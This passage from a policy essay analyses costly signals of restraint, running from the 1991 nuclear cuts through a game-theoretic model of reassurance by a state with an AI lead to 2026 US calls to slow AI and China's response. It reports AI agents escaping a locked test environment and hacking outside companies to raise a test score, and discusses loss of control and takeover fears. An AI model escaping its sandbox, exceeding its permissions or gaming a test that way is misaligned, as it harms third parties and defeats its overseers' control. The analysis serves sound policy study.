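Koch notes that many observers consider the initiatives a failure because of doubts about Russian compliance, while everyone she interviewed for her history considered them a success. The disagreement is mostly about what the initiatives were for. Bush was willing to make his cuts even without a Soviet response, so he lost nothing he had bargained for when Russia backslid. But anyone who took Gorbachev's and Yeltsin's statements as firm commitments had reason to expect more. Koch writes that many Russian officials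 reportedly see the initiatives as an unpleasant reminder of a time when their country was weak, which suggests that a rival may come to resent concessions it made during a crisis once it recovers.

### Which conditions could recur

Several conditions made it easier for Moscow to respond in 1991, and some of them are now missing. START had taken more than ten years to negotiate, and the two sides had just finished destroying the missiles covered by their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. They had already agreed on limits for the most dangerous weapons, which probably made it less risky to cut the others without inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. The Russian government has said it will stay within the treaty's limits for at least a year. In Bidgood and Revill's March 2026 study, Dmitry Stefanovich thought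 it was still doing so to some extent. Such a promise is meant to preserve what a treaty achieved. Bush and Gorbachev were adding to a treaty they had just signed.

By 1991 both sides had also largely finished modernizing their long-range forces. Gorbachev had no new strategic missiles or bombers under development, according to Bidgood and Revill, and Bush had only a few programmes left. The nuclear powers are now modernizing their arsenals, and some are expanding them. Bidgood and Revill expect money and political support for these programmes to level off in the medium term, which could make unilateral cuts easier to match again.

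In 1991, new weapons made restraint easier mainly because the United States was far ahead in accurate conventional arms and felt able to give up nuclear weapons that it could replace. New weapons could again make old ones less useful, but Sokov and Potter warn that NATO might rely more on its nuclear weapons now that others also have long-range conventional ones. Many of the new Russian missiles can carry either kind of warhead, so a rival can't easily tell whether the nuclear warheads have been removed.

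Two later American presidents tried to repeat what George H. W. Bush had done, with less success. In November 2001 George W. Bush told the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that the United States would cut its arsenal by two-thirds, and suggested that both sides do this without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, so they settled on a very short one. In January 2013 Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the New START limit by about a third. Russia refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia is more comfortable with binding agreements and mistrusts informal ones.

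The condition most likely to recur is a danger that threatens both rivals and is too urgent to wait for negotiations to finish. In 1991 the danger was that new states or armed groups would acquire warheads. Bush could act on it without convincing Gorbachev of American goodwill, because Gorbachev feared the same thing. Such a danger can arise suddenly between rivals who distrust each other, and in 1991 leaders with small teams were able to act before the opportunity passed.

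A government that tried this today could avoid some of the disputes of the 1990s by publishing the number of weapons it started with, naming the sites where it would store the rest, and letting its rival watch some of the work without asking for the same access in return. It could also ask its rival early on to clarify a vague promise. Tong Zhao, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, recommends this approach to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He advises other governments to question Beijing about the points that determine whether the pledge is credible, rather than dismiss it.

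## A model of reassurance by a state that may win a decisive AI lead

When Bush and Gorbachev made their cuts in 1991, both governments knew from long experience what the weapons could do, but a state that leads in AI might have to reassure its rival about capabilities that nobody has yet built. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell of GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy use the theory of costly signals to study how the United States could reassure a rival when it may soon be too strong for anyone to punish.

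### The fear of a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will without fear of serious retaliation. Some writers expect that AI systems better than people at almost every mental task will give one country such a lead. The systems might design new weapons, break into computer networks on a huge scale or run very persuasive influence campaigns. A small lead could grow quickly if the leader's AI helped build better AI. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, because the leader would also have to prevent unacceptable harm from a rival's nuclear retaliation.

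A rival might fear such a lead anyway. At worst, it would fear that the leader would end its existence as an independent country, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". It might then even risk nuclear war to stop the leader in time. It would be like the declining state in Powell's calculation, except that the rising state could soon demand almost everything.

Patell and Guest use "restraint" narrowly, to mean that the United States would hold a decisive advantage and choose not to threaten other countries' survival with it. They leave out two other ways to reassure a rival, avoiding building such powerful AI at all and letting the rival keep pace. They therefore examine a very hard case, in which the leader keeps the power to do harm and has to convince its rival that it won't use that power.

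American companies, not the government, are building the most powerful American AI systems, but a rival may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### The game

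Patell and Guest's game has a leader and a rival, and it runs in three stages.

1. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and the rival knows only the odds. The leader promises restraint and may attach a cost, m, to the promise.
2. The rival sees m and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The rival loses V_B, which is more than c. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0.

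Suppose a war would leave each side 10 units worse off, while exploitation would leave the rival 100 worse off and an aggressive leader 50 better off. The rival would wait if it were sure the leader was restrained, and attack if it were sure the leader was aggressive and free to act.

The four kinds of cost that Quek distinguished differ in when the leader has to pay m.

| Kind of cost | If the rival attacks | If the leader exploits its advantage | If the leader holds back |
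|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Installment | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Tying hands | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| Reducible | Pays | Pays | Recovers its payment |

### Why sunk and installment costs reveal nothing

Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two types. If one did, a restrained leader would pay m, an aggressive one would not, and the rival would attack any leader that had not paid.

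A restrained leader that pays ends with −m, because the rival waits and the leader then holds back. If it doesn't pay, the rival takes it for an aggressive leader and attacks, which leaves it with −c. It therefore pays only if

m ≤ c.

An aggressive leader that doesn't pay also ends with −c. If it copies the restrained leader, the rival waits, and the aggressive leader exploits its advantage and ends with V_D − m. It refuses to copy only if V_D − m ≤ −c, which means

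m ≥ V_D + c.

No m can satisfy both conditions, because V_D is greater than zero. In the numerical example, a restrained leader would pay at most 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because it would also gain the 50. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. Burning money failed in the same way in the simpler example of a leader trying to avoid an arms race.

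Installment costs fail for the same reason. If the rival has not attacked, the leader incurs them whether or not it exploits its advantage, so both inequalities stay the same.

In the 1997 model by Fearon that Patell and Guest adapted, a state uses costly signals to show that it is willing to fight, and a state that bluffs may end up in a war it does not want. But a leader with a decisive advantage faces almost no danger when it breaks its promise, so nothing at the last stage deters it from making a false promise earlier.

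### Why a penalty must be as large as the prize

Tying hands penalizes the leader only if it breaks its promise, but it still does not separate the types. An aggressive leader can make the promise, keep it and get 0, which is better than the −c it would get from a war. Both types therefore promise, and the rival learns nothing about which one it faces.

The promise can still reassure the rival by changing what an aggressive leader will do. At the last stage, such a leader compares V_D − m, its gain after paying the penalty, with the 0 it gets for holding back. It holds back only if

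m ≥ V_D.

In the example, the penalty has to be at least 50. A rival that sees a penalty that large can wait even if it is certain that the leader is aggressive. If the penalty is only 40, an aggressive leader still gains 10 by breaking its word, so the rival has to rely on its own estimate of the leader's type. It should then wait only if it puts the chance of an aggressive leader at 10 percent or less, which is the cost of war divided by the loss from exploitation.

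Reducible costs give the same condition. The leader incurs m in advance and recovers it if it holds back, so an aggressive leader again compares V_D − m with 0.

Patell and Guest found one case in which tying hands does separate the types. An aggressive leader may fear leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might catch up. If that prospect lowers its payoff by r, separation is possible when r ≥ c and m ≥ V_D + c. In the example, with r at 15 and a penalty of 60, the aggressive leader gets −10 from a war now, −10 from exploiting its advantage and incurring the penalty, and −15 from holding back. It therefore has no reason to make the promise, and its refusal reveals its type. The rival then attacks, so the separation does not prevent war.

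### Growing power and changing minds

Patell and Guest's "power shift problem" is that the penalty for breaking a promise must be large relative to the leader's economy at the time it holds its advantage. A forfeit worth 5% of a country's yearly output today would be worth only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Penalties that depend on other people may shrink even more. Other states can punish a promise-breaker only if it still needs something from them, and voters at home, as Yoder noted, may do little. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that having a reputation at stake can make such assurances credible. They also think a leader would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could prosper as an admired country, but they doubt that these losses are large enough.

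The power shift also limits what the rival can learn from the leader's conduct. The leader's behavior once nothing constrains it would be the most revealing evidence, but it would come too late for the rival to use.

Patell and Guest's type shift problem, a version of Jervis's point about successors, is that a restrained leader may become aggressive. They add that a decisive advantage is so far outside any government's experience that a rival may expect power itself to change the people who hold it.

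They measure the problem with a probability, p, that a restrained leader has turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. If the rival waits, it expects to lose p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. It waits only if

p ≤ c / V_B.

With a war cost of 10 and a loss of 100, the rival can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance of a change. If the advantage comes five years after the promise, that chance has to stay near 2 percent a year, which is a demanding standard for a country that may change its president within that time.

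Patell and Guest present this as a threat to the tying-hands outcome, but the threat is narrower than their appendix suggests. In that outcome the penalty already exceeds an aggressive leader's gain, so a leader that turned aggressive would still hold back. The condition matters if the turn to aggression also raises the gain above the penalty, for instance because the new government values domination more than anyone had expected. p is best read as the chance of a turn that does this.

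The formula also treats every attack as a costly war that is sure to succeed. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, lists many less costly methods, including cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, in an essay collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If sabotage had a cost of only 1 in the example, the rival would tolerate at most a 1 percent chance of a change of heart. If the sabotage had only an even chance of working, the figure would double to 2 percent. A promise strong enough to prevent a war may therefore fail to prevent sabotage.

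### A bigger prize in the two-round example

In Patell and Guest's model, the leader signals once and then becomes supreme. In the two-round example based on Kydd's game, a leader could instead reveal its type by taking a risk in the first round. The following extension, which is in neither Kydd's work nor Patell and Guest's, tests whether taking that risk still reveals the leader's type when the final prize is much larger.

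Let trust stay at 0.5 and let s again be the first round's share of the stakes, but let cheating in the second round now bring an aggressive leader V times the remaining share instead of 1.5 times. If it defects at once, it still averages 0.75s. If it copies a restrained leader's first step and cheats later, it averages 0.5V(1 − s). It refuses to copy if

s ≥ V / (V + 1.5).

A restrained leader's payoffs have not changed, so it will still risk at most two thirds of the stakes.

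| Prize for cheating at the end (V) | Smallest first step an aggressive leader refuses | Does a restrained leader dare to take it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.67 | Only just |
| 6 | 0.80 | No |
| 15 | 0.91 | No |

When V is above 3, no first step separates an aggressive leader from a restrained one. The aggressive leader will accept almost any early loss for a chance at the final prize, and the restrained leader has no such prize to offset the risk.

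The limit of 3 depends on the leader's own trust in its rival. If t is the leader's estimate that the rival is restrained, some step works as long as

V < (1 − 0.5t) / (1 − 1.5t).

The limit is 2 when trust is 0.4 and 7 when trust is 0.6. It disappears once trust reaches two-thirds, because a restrained leader will then risk any share of the stakes. With V at 15, the step would have to put about nine tenths of the stakes at risk. A government that races ahead because it distrusts its rival will therefore find it hard to prove its own good intentions.

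### A leader that slows down

Patell and Guest exclude measures that would keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. They do this to keep their subject clear, but it rules out the kind of signal that worked best in theory, which is giving up the means of aggression. A leader that slows its AI development makes a sacrifice and also reduces the advantage it stands to gain.

If a slower pace halved both the aggressive leader's gain and the rival's loss in the game, the penalty needed to bind the leader would fall from 50 to 25. The rival could tolerate a 20 percent chance of the leader changing its mind, up from 10 percent. In the two-round example, cutting V from 6 to 2.5 would reduce the smallest revealing step from 0.80 to 0.63 of the stakes, a step that a restrained leader would be willing to take.

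Slowing down can also separate the types, but not if a rival always attacks a leader that gives no signal, as Patell and Guest assume, because an aggressive leader facing certain war would slow down too. But the rival may be unable to attack in time. Suppose that there is a 60 percent chance of this, that slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by 3, and that it also cuts an aggressive leader's gain from 50 to 25. These numbers are again an addition to their model.

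| | Slows down | Races on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained leader | −3 | −4 |
| Aggressive leader | 22 | 26 |

A restrained leader that keeps racing gains nothing and has a 40 percent chance of a war that costs it 10. An aggressive leader that keeps racing has a 60 percent chance of gaining 50. Only the restrained leader slows down. If the leader had burned 3 in money instead, an aggressive leader would have copied the signal, because it would have kept its full prize of 50 and ended with 47.

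This result assumes the leader can't quickly recover the ground it gives up. If it can, the gain lost by slowing down is small, and the slowdown is little better than burned money.

### When the rival is not sure

All these calculations depend on the assumption that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that a real rival would doubt this, and that its doubt would make reassurance much easier. The rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise has to hold only until the rival catches up.

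The type shift formula shows how much the rival's doubts matter. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the leader would then get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the leader would use it for conquest. The combined chance is 10 percent, just low enough for the rival in the example to wait. If the rival were certain of the first two, it would attack unless its estimate of the third fell from 40 to 10 percent.

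The leader can weaken these doubts by accident, because a government that promises not to misuse an overwhelming weapon implies that it expects to have one. Patell and Guest say that some of their own proposals, such as new rules for secret AI weapons programmes, carry this danger.

### Is a decisive lead possible?

In his chapter of the same collection, Fearon argues that fears of a decisive lead are largely mistaken because AI will leave every major power vulnerable to nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse would have to go right. If the leader built a near-perfect missile defence, the rival would find other ways to deliver warheads, such as smuggling them into the leader's cities. Faster economic growth through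 AI would not overcome nuclear deterrence either. North Korea's economy is tiny beside its enemies', but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade.

If Fearon is right, an aggressive leader would gain much less than Patell and Guest's hardest case assumes. The rival would also depend less on the leader's word, since it could protect itself with decoys and better-hidden weapons. Fearon still expects a race to keep nuclear forces secure against AI to be expensive and sometimes dangerous. He also thinks an early lead could help a state seize marginal territory, and a leader that promised only not to destroy other countries would not reassure its rival about that.

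Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take the opposite view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect the danger to come from "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The United States and China may be only months apart, but a country that automated its research first could pull far ahead and might then be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. Most of the leading AI companies plan for such a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot base their security on a hope that these companies are wrong.

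Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) questions whether the race has a finish line. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an estimated 12 to 14, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A small gap is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a lead of a few months might become decisive, but it makes it harder for China to know in advance which country to worry about.

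Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more here than the truth, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become supreme may still attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by a researcher at Guest's institute, expects Chinese beliefs to be close to the truth, because China has capable spies and American AI projects are poorly protected. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical of large language models than their American counterparts. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first and then copy them, or might doubt that Washington could control an AI system built by a private company. Chinese leaders who held these views would need little reassurance about American intentions.

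A rival may also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, and a promise of restraint can't address that fear. The IAPS analysis points out that a superintelligent system that escaped American control could disempower China as surely as an American government could. A rival worried about this would want to know how safe the leader's systems are, even if it trusted the leader's intentions.

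### Restraint as a strategy

Some American strategists use "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments, more trade and more investment at home. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen recommend such a policy in *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. They argue that China's pursuit of AI does not threaten American survival, because nuclear weapons protect the United States and several countries will be powerful in AI. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan was already sceptical of the more dramatic predictions about AI.

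The policy aims to persuade Americans that they can worry less about China, but it makes no special effort to reassure China about America. It would loosen domestic regulation and build up American computing power, which a Chinese planner might see as racing. It would also rely less on trade restrictions meant to slow Chinese AI, which the planner might welcome.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They do not propose winning or slowing the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the game, these measures make a preventive attack less likely to succeed but do not change what the rival thinks of American intentions.

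Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), combines promises of restraint with resilience to attack. He expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country the chance to dominate. The United States and China could formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington could avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He sees the pledges as a base for further measures, to be paired with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, a society that can withstand AI-enabled attacks.

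Gradual progress would make a leader's promises easier to believe, because the leader would have many occasions to use its power well or badly while its rival could still respond. If it gained all its power at once, as in Patell and Guest's game, it would have only one occasion. But gradual progress would not remove the difficulty found in Osgood's plan, where an aggressive state behaved well until the last and largest step.

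### Threats in place of promises

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises can work, because states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In their example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise that its purposes were peaceful. They defend the system that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival supremacy. It would start with mild measures and use regular talks to make its limits clear. Inspections could follow.

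Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. Patell and Guest's proofs support part of the distrust argument, since words, money and modest penalties all fail to reassure a rival that is certain of a decisive American lead and of American aggression. But they disagree with that argument about how certain a rival would be. If Russia or China has real doubts on either point, some assurances could keep it from attacking.

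The two camps would also interpret the protection of AI data centres against attack in opposite ways. Mazarr thinks it makes everyone calmer, as do Frelinger and Mueller, because neither side then gains by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state that hardens its projects while refusing talks and transparency confirms its belligerent intentions. In Patell and Guest's game, protection alone doesn't reveal whether a leader is restrained or aggressive, because both types want to be safe from attack. It does make an aggressive leader more likely to get away with racing.

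Patell and Guest recall the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat deters only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies. For a threat of sabotage to make the leader stop a dangerous project, the leader would have to believe that its rival would then leave its remaining data centres alone and would not use the pause to take the lead.

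## American calls to slow AI in 2026 and how China read them

The leader in Patell and Guest's model decides for itself whether to hold back. But in the second half of 2026, the Americans who asked for restraint in AI were company executives and employees, while the president and his senior officials wanted above all to stay ahead of China. The companies called for a slower pace several times and slowed their own work a few times. Chinese officials and state media mostly replied that the Americans were trying to protect their lead.

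### The open letter and Amodei's September essay

On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

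A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Automated AI development is research in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

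The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also accepted that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that a slowdown would have to be collective, and that each participant would need a way to check the others. The signatories were therefore asking for preparation for an agreement, not for a unilateral initiative.

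Willison's copy of the open letter lists 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on the evening of publication, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

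Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training. In September he told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

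The most detailed call came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly helped to build the next ones, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities would, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

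1. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

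Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training. Coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Only the first step was unilateral, and it made Anthropic easier to inspect without slowing its AI development.

Karpf (2026) noted that week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to a December Axios article, *AI leaders beg*.

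### Washington's answer

President Trump answered the next day that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, that the United States was leading China in AI, and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Reuters first reported these remarks, which also appear in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump did favour "guardrails".

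On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. Two days later he argued that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the same newspaper, quotes both men.

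On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms covered how companies supervise their systems and did not limit how fast they build them. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

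### Trump and Xi

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, between the essay and the accord. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

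The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xinhua continued to use "AI" in its reporting.

Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development in the dialogue, but neither government's list of results mentions it. Bessent, who wanted the United States to stay ahead, was to lead the American delegation.

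Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that, according to Bessent, they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel could help in an emergency, but agreeing to it revealed little about American intentions, because an aggressive American government would want one as much as a restrained government would.

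### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

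He saw two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and blocking new models until their safeguards are ready. He preferred blocking because it would give companies a reason to build safer systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A federal centre could decide when a pause was necessary.

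Amodei still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thought democracies could not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also announced several measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

### What the companies gave up

The table lists the few steps that American companies took before December 2026 to slow the building or release of their AI systems, along with Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators. All the entries are actions by OpenAI or Anthropic, not by a federal agency.

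| When | Restraint | Cost | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in October | Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months | Four months of sales | The release date, but not the reason for it |
| July | OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach | Lost training time | Altman's account |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and shelved its largest planned run | Later releases and extra computing power for monitoring | A company blog post |
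| From 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | A delay of unknown length | A press report |
| By November | Anthropic admitted outside evaluators | Some risk to company secrets | The evaluators' names |
| By November | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and restricted its own staff's use of one | Delayed sales and slower work inside the company | A missing product |
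| November | Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks | Six weeks, and the work of staff it moved to safety | Amodei's essay |

The evidence for these entries varies. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei himself described the Mythos delay in October while defending Anthropic's record. The September halt is the least certain, because the details come from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge. The July and August entries may partly describe the same pause.

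The Chinese business newspaper Yicai published the fullest account of the August pause. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes: OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks"), reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its newest models. Some of this work had resumed, but its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI was also adding a system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The company estimated that monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

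Delaying a product was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which could not easily afford it. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion disappointed investors, when Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. But Liu also quoted readers who suspected that "safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and who pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it was the real reason.

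OpenAI paused because it could not be sure of controlling its own systems. An American government that planned to use AI against China would also want agents that obeyed orders and stayed inside their test environments. Both a restrained and an aggressive state would therefore pause to repair a safety system, so a rival can learn from the pause that the danger is real, but not what the leader intends.

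No accident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called it "very substantial" for a race in which the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

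What Anthropic gave up by pausing is harder to judge than the length of the pause. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public that month, and they rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise may have had other causes, including rumours that weekend of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company, but the share price gave a rival no evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic also planned to try a waiting period of 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require.

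One purpose of the six-week delay was to make the new model harder to steal. An American might see this as prudent, since a stolen model could end up with someone reckless. But China is among the states Americans most want to keep the models from, so a Chinese official could see the delay as time spent strengthening the American lead.

### How Chinese officials and commentators responded

The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. He did not dispute that AI was dangerous. By Chen's account, the ministry was objecting to Amodei's remarks about China, particularly that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

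Global Times was blunter, arguing on 16 September that the Americans who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the paper that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of a slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet brought them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought the Americans assumed that others would treat them as they would treat others.

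Ma's prediction was too strong. OpenAI had already announced a pause when he made it, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. His account of the motive has better support, because Amodei had written that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Karpf raised the same suspicion in the United States, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, though he allowed that the concern might be genuine.

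Reagan's officials suspected Gorbachev of the same motive when he proposed a test moratorium. Chinese readers in 2026 had more evidence for such a suspicion, because the American proposals stated that the United States would keep its lead.

Liu's article, which appeared before Amodei turned the subject towards China, came closest to a face-value reading. Liu attributed OpenAI's pause to recent accidents, including unauthorized actions online by new models from both companies, which a British government report had described. She reported doubts about whether outsiders could check the company's claims and whether it could stay cautious under commercial pressure, but none about American strategy. This is one article in a business newspaper, but it suggests that readers more easily accept a company's explanation of a pause if the company does not also discuss how to stay ahead of their country.

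Xin Qiang, a scholar of American politics at Fudan University in Shanghai, took a position between the two. He thought that Washington's fear of being overtaken was crowding out safety, and warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages, which leaves room for rules that do not. But Xin, like the other experts, was speaking to a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's publishing group, and the newspaper chose whom to quote. Historians can read what Gorbachev's advisers told one another about Bush's 1991 speech, but they have no comparable record of what Chinese leaders privately thought in 2026.

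The Chinese government was friendlier in its actions than its newspapers' coverage suggested. Less than two weeks after Guo's statement, it agreed to the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. This is consistent with the government believing the danger was real but distrusting the Americans warning about it.

### Whether a company's restraint counts as the state's

The distrust was easier to sustain because Anthropic, the company calling most insistently for a slowdown, was also among the most openly opposed to China. It had published an essay on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and should avoid "squandering our advantage". Amodei also listed turning away customers under Chinese control among the company's costly choices. Anthropic sacrificed revenue by refusing them, but to a Chinese official it was denying China access to its AI rather than showing restraint.

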